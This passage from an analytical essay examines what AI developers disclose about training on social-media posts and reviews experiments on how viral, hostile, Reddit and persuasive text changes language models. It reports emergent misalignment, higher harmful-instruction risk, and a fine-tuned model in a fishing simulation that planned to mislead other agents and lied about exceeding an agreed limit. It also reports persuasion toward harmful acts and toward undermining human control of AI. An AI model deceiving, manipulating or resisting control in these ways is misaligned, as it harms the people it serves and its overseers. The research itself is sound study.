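SpacexAI (formerly xAI) is the clearest case. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists posts from X (formerly Twitter) among its pretraining text, along with scientific text, legal documents and source code. The company says it filtered the data for quality and safety and excluded posts by users who had opted out, but it gives no proportions and does not say whether popular posts were more likely to be included. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* lists a clause on public X posts and engagement data in the July 2026 version of xAI's privacy policy. Even if the company uses engagement data, that wouldn't establish that it selects training text by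 likes.

Meta also used publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts for its Muse Spark model, according to Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Meta says on its transparency site that public content from its products helps models to be "contextually aware" and to behave as people expect. That gives Meta a reason to want text that sounds like ordinary users, which makes these posts more relevant to the model's default style than a few extra web pages would be. Meta mentions "ratings" among its methods for curating data but does not say who or what did the rating.

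Reddit sells access to its data. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that the company's shares fell by 21% in August 2026 after it announced no new licensing agreements with AI developers. A license could supply whole discussions, unlike WebText, which contained the pages that Reddit users linked to but not their arguments about them. OpenAI says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it obtained some data through partnerships, but it names no partner. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. Its list of crawled sources includes "community and general-interest sites", which may or may not include Reddit or hobby forums.

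Companies may not filter these posts the way they filter web pages. An educational filter strict enough to remove most angry commentary would also remove most of X, so a company that wants its model to know what people are saying today would have little reason to use one on those posts. The calculation above, in which the educational filter more than cancelled the effect of popularity, may therefore not apply to a platform's own posts.

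### What developers do not disclose

The EU's AI Act requires the three summaries. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they should include detailed descriptions of public and private datasets and a list of all large public ones. But the official form requires little that would help estimate how much popularity-selected text a model was trained on. Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens", according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters all fall into that range. Maynard notes elsewhere that the form does not require exact token counts or the proportion from each source.

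If a company trained on 300 billion tokens of social media posts, those posts would make up 3% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens but only 0.75% of one of 40 trillion. The company would tick the same box for any total above 10 trillion. Without knowing what share of the data the posts make up, nobody can match a released model to the doses of hostile text that researchers use in controlled experiments.

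Many summaries are vague, even for this kind of document. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading them, and the AI Accountability Lab publishes the results in *GPAI Training Transparency*. The summary for GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, those for Muse Spark and Claude Fable 5.1 each get a C and a D+, and the one for Grok 4.5 gets a C for both. The lab found no summary for 46 models that it believes need one. In its notes on the earlier GPT-5.5, the lab faults OpenAI for not properly listing the most relevant crawled domains.

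California has required a high-level summary of training data since January 2026. xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

Social media posts therefore reach the training data of at least two leading developers, Meta and SpacexAI. Neither discloses what share of the data these posts make up, how many of them are viral, or how often the model trains on them. If Grok produced angrier text than GPT-6 Astra, nobody outside the companies could attribute the difference to training on posts from X, because the models also differ in their other data, their filters and their post-training.

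Outsiders can learn more about the training data of some open models. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and Maynard says its developers report using only public datasets. Anyone with enough storage could measure the moral outrage in those datasets, but that wouldn't show what is in the training data of the most widely used assistants.

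## Controlled experiments that train models on viral posts

Outsiders cannot see how many viral posts went into a released model, but they can train an open model further on posts they choose and see what changes. Shuo Xing, Junyuan Hong and colleagues did this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (published October 2025, revised October 2026), the closest existing test of whether training on viral text changes a model's default style. They tested whether trivial, popular posts damage a model's reasoning, safety and "personality", but did not measure outrage, moralizing, overstatement or persuasion. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication, although *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reuses the data to test methods of tracing a model's behavior back to its training examples.

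### The posts

The researchers used a million posts from a public collection of tweets from 2021 to 2023. They measured a tweet's popularity by adding up its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their "engagement junk" was tweets with a popularity above 500 and fewer than 30 tokens. They added the length limit because short tweets tend to attract more engagement and they regard brevity as a rough sign of shallow content. The control tweets had more than 100 tokens and a popularity of zero. The collection yielded only about 1.22 million tokens of control text, so the researchers cut the junk to the same size.

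The junk and control sets have the same number of tokens, but the junk set has many more tweets. Control tweets are more than 100 tokens each, so the control set has at most about 12,000 of them, while the junk set has at least 40,000. The junk training data therefore contains more than three times as many text endings, usually after a sentence or two.

The control tweets are also unusual. Only 1.3% of the tweets in the collection were longer than 100 tokens, even fewer than the 2.8% with a popularity above 500. About a fifth of the control tweets were near-duplicates, compared with 6% of the junk, so some may be spam or copied announcements. The researchers also dropped every tweet with characters outside the basic English set, which excluded tweets with emoji, a common way of showing anger on Twitter.

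The engagement junk was angrier than the control text but still not very angry. Xing and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over 5,000 tweets from each set. On a scale from 0 to 1, anger averaged 0.016 in the junk and 0.003 in the control tweets, and negative sentiment averaged 0.175 and 0.058. If we read the anger score as the share of angry tweets, about one junk tweet in sixty was angry, or some 20,000 tokens, and not all of that anger would have been moral outrage. A model that copied these proportions would still write calmly most of the time. The experiment therefore trained its models heavily on short, popular text that contained little anger.

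### The training

The researchers trained four open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and all had already been through post-training. The researchers continued pretraining each model on the chosen tweets, making three passes over them. They then trained each model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers, to restore its behavior as an assistant. The base models in the comparisons below are the same models with the Alpaca step but no tweets. The researchers also trained on mixtures in which junk made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the text. The training did not reward any of these models for writing something popular, unlike training on the messages an audience prefers.

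### Personality scores

Xing and colleagues measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test in which the model reads about a situation and chooses what to do. Its makers expanded a set of personality statements, such as "I am talkative", into about 1,600 descriptions, then used GPT-4 to write five scenarios with questions for each. A model gets a score from 0 to 100 on each of eight traits. The table shows four of them, with scores for the base model, the model trained on control tweets and the model trained on engagement junk, in that order.

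| Model | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 / 39.7 / 75.7 | 33.5 / 21.9 / 47.0 | 17.8 / 23.7 / 33.0 | 75.6 / 75.3 / 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 / 0.3 / 1.1 | 9.8 / 14.2 / 13.3 | 20.4 / 24.1 / 21.8 | 84.8 / 84.7 / 82.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 / 0.8 / 2.1 | 27.4 / 12.0 / 19.9 | 48.0 / 18.0 / 26.1 | 55.9 / 81.8 / 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 / 4.4 / 12.2 | 20.0 / 19.9 / 30.0 | 26.7 / 27.5 / 25.2 | 71.6 / 75.1 / 72.8 |

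The most striking result is Llama's psychopathy score, which rose by 73.5 points, from 2.2 to 75.7, after training on engagement junk (short, popular tweets). But training on the control set, long tweets that nobody had liked or answered, raised it by 37.5 points, so about 51% of the rise also appears without any viral text. In the first version of the study, where control tweets could have a popularity of up to 500, the control score was 33.5 and the corresponding share was 43%. In both versions, the effect specific to short, popular tweets is much smaller than the full rise.

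For narcissism, by contrast, the control tweets lowered Llama's score and the junk raised it. The two trained models differ by 25.1 points, almost twice the 13.5-point difference between the base model and the junk-trained model. Without a control group, comparing a model before and after training on viral posts can therefore exaggerate their effect or hide part of it.

Of the other three models, only the smallest scored much higher on psychopathy with junk than with control tweets, by 7.8 points. Qwen3 4B scored far lower after training on junk than before (2.1 against 21.5), because training on either kind of tweet, followed by the Alpaca examples, improved its scores on most traits. Xing and colleagues summarize their results across the four models with Hedges' g, which is about 0.35 for the psychopathy scores in the table. This value combines a huge difference in Llama with almost none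 in two of the others, rather than reflecting a modest effect on models in general. Llama accounts for 36 of the 45.9 points of difference between junk and control, added up over all four models.

The evidence on agreeableness is weaker but more consistent. All four models scored lower after training on junk tweets than after training on control tweets, Llama by 11 points and each Qwen model by 2 to 3. If junk made no difference, all four would still differ in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so this is suggestive at best.

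None of these traits is outrage. Psychopathy means callousness and a lack of remorse, whereas people who express outrage at least claim to care that someone did wrong. A model that picks callous answers is not necessarily more moralizing, and may be less so. Lower agreeableness is closer to the hostility that often accompanies outrage, but people can be disagreeable about things that have nothing to do with morality. Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends, is the most relevant to persuasion. Training on junk rather than the control tweets raised it by 8 or 9 points in two models and lowered it by about 2 points in the other two. Even a clear rise would only show that a model selects manipulative options from a list, not that it writes manipulatively when trying to persuade.

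A model damaged by training might no longer follow the scenarios in a multiple-choice test and might answer more or less at random. If half the options express the trait, random answers score about 50, so Llama's rise from 2.2 to 39.7 after the control tweets could be partly confusion. Confusion can't be the whole explanation, since Llama scored 75.7 after the viral tweets, well above 50. Its conscientiousness score also stayed between 89 and 90 in the base model and after both kinds of tweet, which a model answering at random could not achieve. Xing and colleagues defend the test because it asks for decisions in concrete situations, while an ordinary questionnaire asks people to describe themselves. That is a fair reply to the complaint that a model can make up a self-description, but the test still supplies the answers, so it can't measure the tone a model adopts when it writes its own.

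### How the scores change with the dose

The table shows Llama's scores as the share of engagement junk in the mixture increases. The row marked "first version" comes from the project page of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, which still gives the results from 2025. The reasoning score is the percentage of hard school science questions that Llama answered correctly.

| Llama 3 8B | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
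|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Agreeableness | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| Narcissism | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Psychopathy (first version) | 33.5 | 30.0 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 75.7 |

Reasoning and agreeableness fall steadily as the share of junk rises, as we would expect from a causal effect. Psychopathy does not rise steadily in either version of the experiment. With equal parts junk and control text, Llama scored 57.2 in the first version and 29.4 in the revision. The stated difference is that the control text in the first version was long tweets with a popularity of up to 500, while the revision used long tweets with a popularity of zero. It is hard to see why that would change the psychopathy score by 28 points, when the difference between pure control text and pure junk is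 36 points. The tables give one score for each mixture and don't show how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the training, so some of Llama's psychopathy result may be due to chance.

The smallest Qwen model better supports the researchers' conclusion. Its psychopathy scores at the five doses were 4.4, 4.7, 6.3, 7.3 and 12.2, a small but consistent rise. Chance variation in a single training run is less likely to produce this pattern. The larger Qwen models show no comparable trend.

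### Posts chosen for a sensational style

A separate part of the experiment is more directly relevant to overstatement. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted tweets into "junk" and "high-quality" by content, regardless of popularity. Its instructions defined junk as conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, unsupported assertions, clickbait, misinformation, spam, very brief posts without substance, and posts that show off holidays or perfect relationships. High-quality tweets were accurate, thoughtful or educational. The researchers trained the same four models on these sets in the same way.

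The effects of sensational tweets were erratic and smaller than those of engagement junk. Llama's psychopathy score was 25.8 after training on high-quality tweets and 46.1 after training on sensational ones, but its lowest score, 9.3, came after training on a mixture that was 80% sensational. In the Qwen models, the scores after high-quality and sensational tweets differed by less than one point. All four models were more agreeable after sensational tweets than after high-quality ones, by 11.4 points in Llama and by 1.6 to 5.7 points in the others. Agreeableness moved in the opposite direction in the engagement experiment.

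The mixed contents of the set may explain some of this. A boast about a beach holiday, which is probably cheerful, counts as junk just as a conspiracy theory about vaccines does. The automatic classifiers scored the sensational tweets slightly higher for anger than the high-quality ones (0.013 against 0.006) but lower on average for negative sentiment (0.199 against 0.254). Xing and colleagues attribute the difference in negative sentiment to long political commentary among the high-quality tweets. Such commentary probably contains moralizing, so a model trained on the high-quality set could well have learned more moralizing than one trained on the junk.

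The labels are also rough. An earlier version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, submitted to ICLR 2026, reports that three graduate students labeled a random sample of tweets and that GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 107 of 141, or 76%. Calling every tweet high-quality would have matched the students about 61% of the time. The students rated roughly three in ten of the tweets that GPT-4o-mini called junk as high-quality. Such errors make the two sets more alike and would weaken any real effect.

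More important for overstatement, the researchers never tested whether the trained models exaggerate. Llama answered 67.7% of the hard science questions correctly after training on the sensational tweets and 76.6% after training on the high-quality ones, but a model could have started to exaggerate without changing any of the study's scores. The sensational tweets contain the exaggerated claims that a test of this would need, and researchers could run it by asking the trained models to summarize modest evidence and checking what they claim.

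### Popularity and length

Engagement junk was both short and popular, so its effects could come from either property. To separate them, Xing and colleagues trained Llama on sets of tweets chosen by only one of these properties. They compared tweets under 30 tokens with tweets over 100, and tweets with popularity above 500 with tweets at zero. The next table gives the difference between junk and control on three tests. The science questions are those above. In the long-document test, a model must find and combine information scattered through a long text. The last row uses AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated how dangerous the model's replies were, and a higher score is worse.

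| Junk minus control | Length alone | Popularity alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | −10.0 | −16.6 | −14.9 |
| Long documents | −16.9 | −13.7 | −18.7 |
| Harmful instructions (risk) | +28.6 | +6.4 | +20.8 |

Training on short tweets raised the risk score on harmful instructions by 28.6 points, whatever their popularity, while training on popular tweets raised it by only 6.4. The study's evidence that viral content makes models unsafe therefore largely reflects the shortness of the viral tweets.

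Popularity mattered more for reasoning, and here length is not a plausible explanation. Tweets with a popularity above 500 made up 2.84% of the tweets in the collection and 2.86% of its tokens, so they were about as long as the average tweet. Tweets with a popularity of zero made up 42.7% of the tweets but 39.0% of the tokens, so they were a little shorter. The popular tweets were therefore about 10% longer on average than the ignored ones, yet Llama still reasoned worse after training on them. Something else about popular tweets must have caused this, perhaps their subjects or the kind of people who write them. The researchers call popularity a "non-semantic" measure because it takes no account of content, but the model was trained only on the tweets' text, so popularity must have been associated with some difference in that text.

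This is the experiment's best evidence that virality itself affects training. But the researchers ran this comparison on only these three tests and published no personality scores for it, so Llama's 36-point difference in psychopathy may come from popularity, brevity or both. The popularity-only models would also be the right ones to test for outrage and moralizing, because their training texts differed in popularity but hardly at all in length.

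On two of the three tests in the table, tweets that were both short and popular did less damage than tweets chosen for only one of those properties. The two properties may interact in a complicated way, but a simpler explanation is that such scores vary by several points from one training run to the next. If so, the 6.4-point effect of popularity on harmful instructions is doubtful, though the 16.6-point effect on reasoning is large enough to take seriously.

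### Viral tweets against ordinary text

The control tweets were long and got few reactions, the opposite extreme from the junk tweets. A developer who collected tweets without regard to popularity would get mostly short posts with few reactions. For the revised version, Xing and colleagues therefore trained Llama on the same amount of randomly chosen tweets, and separately on the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages.

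| What Llama 3 8B trained on | Science questions | Long documents | Harmful instructions (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text (base) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Engagement junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The random tweets did much of the damage that the viral ones did. On long documents, Llama scored 18.7 points lower after engagement junk than after the control tweets, but only 5.4 points lower than after random tweets. The same change of comparison shrinks the gap from 20.8 points to 5.7 on harmful instructions, and from 14.9 to 9.6 on science questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem extends beyond an extreme selection to ordinary scraping of Twitter. That is a reasonable conclusion about Twitter, but the result gives less support to the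 idea that virality causes the harm, since most of the harm on two of the three tests would occur with tweets nobody had selected for popularity.

Training on even clean web pages raised the risk score from 61.4 to 75.2, half of the rise caused by engagement junk, and lowered the science score by 10.6 points. Any further training of this kind disturbs what the model learned in post-training. This might also explain the rise in psychopathy after the control tweets, because a model that loses some of its harmlessness training may also choose more callous answers. However, the risk and psychopathy scores do not track each other closely. Llama's risk score was higher after the high-quality tweets (83.8) than after the long, ignored ones (68.0), but its psychopathy score was lower (25.8 against 39.7). The researchers published no personality scores for random tweets or C4, which would have helped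 test this explanation.

### A change in how the model writes

The study comes closest to measuring style in its reasoning test, which required Llama to write out its thinking before answering. After training on engagement junk, Llama often skipped this step. GPT-4o-mini classified the wrong answers by type of failure and found no reasoning in 74.8% of them. Xing and colleagues call this "thought-skipping", a term that also covers answers with no plan and plans left unfinished. Training on short tweets chosen without regard to popularity produced fewer wrong answers (402 compared with 501, out of 1,172 questions), and only 29.8% of those lacked reasoning.

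The assistant picked up terseness from tweets and kept it after a round of instruction tuning, even though none of the questions was about Twitter and the prompt explicitly asked for step-by-step thinking. This makes it more plausible that other habits, such as indignation, could carry over too. But a habit is much easier to pick up when it appears in all of the training text, and every tweet in the junk set was short, while perhaps one in sixty was angry.

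A model that states conclusions without giving reasons might also sound more certain than it should. The researchers recorded only whether Llama's answers were right and how its reasoning failed, so their results don't show whether it sounded too certain.

### Attempts to undo the damage

The researchers tried several ways to remove the effects of viral text from the version of Llama trained entirely on engagement junk. They increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, the whole of Alpaca, which has 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, and on up to 1.2 million tokens of control tweets, each followed by instruction tuning.

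Instruction tuning helped most, but even the best results fell short of the base model. The extra training narrowed Llama's gap from 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions, from 22.9 to 9 on long documents, and from 27.4 to 17.4 on harmful instructions. Xing and colleagues conclude that the model has internalized the damage. Viral text doesn't explain all of the remaining gap, since the control tweets had also left Llama 5.1 points behind on science, 4.2 on long documents and 6.6 on harmful instructions.

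Feedback worked better against thought-skipping than these figures suggest. When GPT-4o-mini criticized Llama's answers and asked for revisions, thought-skipping fell to about the base model's level after six rounds. When Llama criticized its own answers, it also skipped fewer steps but made more mistakes overall. Llama could evidently still write out its reasoning when a stronger model told it what was missing, so at least some of the loss was in its default behavior rather than its ability.

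It is unclear how far this applies to commercial assistants. Alpaca is a small, general-purpose dataset, and developers use far more post-training, including reinforcement learning. They can also train against an indignant tone, which the researchers did not try. The researchers also did not repeat the personality test after these repairs, so it is unknown whether Llama's psychopathy score fell.

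### Differences from real training

In the experiment, the models were trained on the tweets after post-training, with no other text mixed in, and then on the Alpaca examples. A company that includes posts in pretraining mixes them with far more text of other kinds and does post-training afterwards. The 1.22 million tokens of junk would make up about one part in eight million of a 10-trillion-token dataset. Such a small amount probably changed Llama so much more because it came late in training than because tweets have an unusually strong effect. The experiment is a better guide to what could happen if a company kept a finished model up to date by training it on recent posts.

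Mixing in control tweets seems to help even then. With 20% junk and 80% control tweets, Llama's scores in the revised version were almost the same as with no junk: 71.2 against 72.1 on science questions, 89.7 both times on long documents, and 68.6 against 68.0 on harmful instructions. Viral posts probably make up much less than a fifth of a general dataset. The finding is uncertain, because in the first version 20% junk raised the risk score from 77.6 to 91.6, and the smallest Qwen model lost 5.4 points on long documents with the same share of junk.

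The results also depend on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model. When the researchers cut it to a tenth, the gap between the junk and control models on long documents shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. The model also learned less from the tweets, as its higher training loss shows. A developer can therefore limit the damage by lowering the learning rate, but the model will also learn less of what is useful in the new text.

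Larger models may lose about as much as smaller ones. The researchers also trained Llama 3 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, on engagement junk. Its score on the hard science questions, without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 57.8 to 52.7, while the 8B model's fell from 47.5 to 41.6. However, the researchers did not train the larger model on control tweets, so some of its loss may come from further training of any kind.

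## Controlled experiments on hostile, conversational and persuasive text

Perhaps one in sixty of the viral tweets that Xing and colleagues used was angry, so their experiment could not show what a model learns from mostly hostile text. Other researchers have trained models on hostile posts, Reddit arguments and persuasive essays. They did not select this text for popularity, but it shares features with viral text. Their experiments can show whether a style or an attitude spreads from the training examples to answers on other topics.

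### Broad changes from narrow training

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change a model's behavior on many others. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then made anti-human remarks and expressed harmful desires in answer to questions unrelated to code (summarized in Cundy, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, 2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning, but its cause is still disputed.

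One explanation is that the model adopts a persona. Kang and colleagues describe a model as a mixture of speakers. If so, training on code that harms its user makes malicious speakers more likely in every context, including conversations about dinner or politics. By the same reasoning, a model trained on outraged posts might pick up other habits of the people who write them.

Cundy proposes that the training method also matters. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. A setting called the rank determines how many. Cundy hypothesizes that this constraint makes it easier to change the model's whole character than to teach it one narrow skill. In tests with ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at about 50. Two of the experiments described below, on views of people and on persuasion, used rank 32, which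 is fairly close to the peak, so they may show broader changes than training the whole model would.

An offensive style may be enough to cause such a change, even when the content is harmless. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, an informal forum experiment, produced the effect on the first attempt by training on vulgar but harmless answers. Another forum experiment, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, used swearing and produced a different persona from the one that insecure code produces. This suggests that the style of the training text affects what kind of character emerges.

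In the swearing experiment, the language models that graded the answers marked profane ones down even when instructed to judge only the content. A grader might likewise treat an indignant answer as a harmful one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that measured misalignment can change substantially when a different grader scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

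The changes also vary from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A test with only a few prompts could therefore miss a change or exaggerate it.

### Reddit replies

Conversational text resembles social media more than code does. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, to write counterspeech, replies that challenge toxic comments or try to calm their writers. To make the replies suit Reddit, they trained some versions on about 7,500 comment-reply pairs, chosen at random rather than by votes, from five political forums. Google's Perspective API, a program that estimates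 how likely a text is to make people leave a discussion, rated 19% of these pairs as toxic.

Each version of the model then answered the same 128 toxic comments. The original model wrote no toxic replies. A version trained on MultiCONAN, a curated set of hateful messages and responses to them, wrote one. A version trained on both MultiCONAN and the Reddit pairs wrote 17, or 13%. Across all the versions tested, Cima and colleagues estimate that adding the Reddit pairs multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. They never trained a version on the Reddit pairs without MultiCONAN, so their results don't show what the Reddit pairs do alone.

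A model that copies its training data should pick up some of this hostility. But every test prompt Cima and colleagues used was itself a toxic comment, which makes a hostile reply more likely. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models gave toxic replies to offensive prompts, in some cases with a toxicity probability above 98%, and that versions trained to follow instructions did so much less. Cima and colleagues' Reddit training may have made their models better at imitating Reddit arguments without changing how they answer neutral questions.

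Fine-tuning also made the models sound less like moderators. Cima and colleagues counted a reply as having a moderating frame if it asked the other person to behave differently, appealed to a norm or opened with an instruction. Every reply from the original model had such a frame, but 83% of the replies from the version trained only on MultiCONAN did not. The researchers attribute the change mainly to MultiCONAN, which multiplied the odds of a reply without the frame by 7.3, and less to Reddit, which multiplied them by 2.1. Responses in MultiCONAN rebut a hateful claim without addressing the person who made it, while Reddit users mostly just join the argument.

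The fine-tuning as a whole made the model less preachy. Explicit appeals to norms appeared in 96% of replies from versions without fine-tuning and in 20% of those from fine-tuned versions, though some of the drop may be due to length, since the average reply shrank from 73 tokens to 17. Training on Reddit arguments did make the model ruder, so a study that measured only toxicity would have missed the drop in moralizing. People who rated the replies found those from the fine-tuned models less machine-like, but also less adequate and less likely to persuade. They saw no replies above the toxicity threshold, so the ratings don't cover the most toxic ones.

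### A bleak view of people

Viral posts also make claims about what people are like, and a model could learn these claims as well as the tone. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this with invented documents about people who use AI assistants. They started from 1,625 realistic uses, such as a researcher surveying a field, and had a language model write four matched sets of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents about them. Most users want to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit others in the antisocial set, where the researcher leaves out contrary evidence and misleads funders. The other two sets describe, respectively, users who pursue legitimate personal goals and users who simply want to finish the task. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on each set.

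The antisocial model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In one test question, a woman who had done a lot for her husband that year did not feel like helping him negotiate a car repair. The original model described her as unappreciated and "seeking emotional balance", while the antisocial model described her as wanting to punish him.

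Seeing wrongdoing and blaming someone for it are both part of moral outrage, so this is some of the most relevant evidence available. But the antisocial model was more willing than the original to help with malicious requests, with an assistance score of 0.27 against 0.03, and slightly less willing to help with harmless ones. A moralizing model would probably refuse the malicious requests and lecture the user.

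The antisocial model also became manipulative. In a simulation, five agents share a lake, decide privately how much fish to catch each month, and then discuss the results. Five copies of the original model kept the lake stocked for all 12 months. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one of them with the antisocial model, the fish ran out early in all 15 runs. In every run, its private reasoning in the first month included a plan to mislead the others. In one case it decided to exceed a limit the group had agreed on, then told the group that its catch was "a miscalculation on my part".

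#### How much text it took

The researchers then mixed antisocial documents with ordinary web text, so that the antisocial documents made up 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100% of a fixed training budget of 42.6 million tokens. They asked each model whether it agreed with the antisocial description of users. Models trained on web text alone agreed 13.3% of the time, while those trained with 1% antisocial documents agreed 64.4% of the time. By a rough calculation from the average document length, that 1% is about 120 different documents, each used about three times.

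The models' behavior followed a different pattern from their stated beliefs. In a trust game, the model has $10 and can send some of it to a stranger, who receives three times that amount and may return part of it. Models trained with 1% antisocial documents sent $4.38 on average, and those trained only on antisocial documents sent $3.51. Kumar and colleagues repeated the series with a second antisocial set, from which they had tried to remove descriptions of how AI assistants behave. At 1%, endorsement was again 64.4%, but the models sent $5.41. At 100%, they sent $4.88. Models with the same endorsement rate therefore sent different amounts, and raising the antisocial share from 1% to 100% reduced the amount sent by less than a dollar in both series.

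The 1% result shows that a small share of text can matter, but 1% of angry posts in pretraining would probably have a smaller effect. The antisocial documents all supported the same conclusion, whereas viral posts contradict one another. The training also came after post-training, as with the viral tweets, and this probably magnified its effect.

#### Claims and emotional tone

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the changes came more from the gloomy tone of the antisocial documents than from their claims. They trained a model on 8,432 documents full of grief, dread and bitterness about misfortunes nobody had caused, such as a frost that ruined an orchard. This model did not become suspicious of users. It rarely described them as manipulative, and it helped with requests about as often as the original model. A second model, trained on joyful documents about good luck, behaved similarly.

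Strong emotion without blame was therefore not enough to make a model hostile. Outrage combines strong emotion with blame, but none of the training sets was made up of outraged text, so the experiment did not test its effect. The researchers also trained only one model on each of the two emotional sets.

The style of the sad documents did carry over in one setting, the fishing simulation. The model was supposed to state how much fish it would catch, but it wrote long tales of misfortune and often gave no number. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the role-playing prompt encouraged this. On requests for everyday advice, the model scored close to the original model on how it validated users and framed its answers. This is consistent with a model learning a style but using it only when the prompt resembles a story.

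An earlier comparison scored the tone of the models' replies from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). The original model averaged +1.03, and so did a model trained on dispassionate accounts of accidents and crimes. The antisocial model, trained on documents that portrayed people as exploiters, averaged −0.34, even though many of those documents were in sober genres such as research papers and policy briefs. Removing insults and capital letters from viral posts might therefore do little good if the remaining text still portrays most people as dishonest.

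### Persuasive arguments

A model can also learn to argue from calm text. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced a test called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE). It has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial political or social views, conspiracy theories, claims that would undermine human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture.

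For each claim, the tested model talks to a second model that plays a user. The simulated user starts with a belief in the claim of 0 to 20 out of 100 and explains why. The tested model is instructed to persuade the user that the claim is true. A third model reads the conversation and labels whether the tested model's latest message attempts to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, tried to persuade users toward 59 of the 100 plainly harmful acts, although it refused every direct request for help with such acts.

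The labels are reasonably reliable. Three researchers labeled a sample of messages, excluding refusals, and the evaluator model agreed with their majority label on 84% of them. APE uses only two labels because the evaluator could not finely grade the strength of an attempt. When Kowal and colleagues had five different models label the same conversations about harmful acts, the attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%, so differences of only a few points between studies that use different evaluators are unreliable.

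Chang and colleagues adapted APE to test whether a model persuades without being asked. Their version, UnPromptedAPE, removed the instruction to persuade but kept the claims, the doubtful simulated user and the labels. They used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and report on its first reply in each conversation.

#### Fine-tuning on truthful arguments

The training data came from 1,294 short arguments about 56 claims, which Durmus and colleagues had collected to study how persuasive language models are. The claims were not strongly polarized, and the collection avoided malicious content. Chang and colleagues removed the 280 deliberately deceptive arguments and trained the model on the rest, with each claim as the user's message and an argument for it as the assistant's answer. The table shows how often the model then tried to persuade the user of a claim.

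| Type of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial views | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The original model usually acknowledged several points of view, while the fine-tuned model often took a side. When a simulated user saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, the fine-tuned model replied that the taste of fresh juice was "simply unparalleled". This reply is a small example of overstatement as well as persuasion, though Chang and colleagues did not measure overstatement. The training arguments contained no conspiracy theories or harmful acts, so the model must have learned a general habit of arguing for claims.

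The size of that habit is uncertain. If each percentage comes from one reply to each of 100 claims, the rise on conspiracy theories is much too large to be chance, the rise on opinions is borderline, and the other two increases could easily be chance. Chang and colleagues trained the model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. They did not have people check the labels in the unprompted version.

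The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained on the same number of neutral answers, so fine-tuning of any kind may have caused some of the change, as it did with the viral tweets.

The result for controversial views may be partly an artifact. UnPromptedAPE counts only attempts to argue for the stated claim, not against it, so a fine-tuned model that argued more often on both sides could get the same score. The original model's rate was also already 78%, which left little room for an increase.

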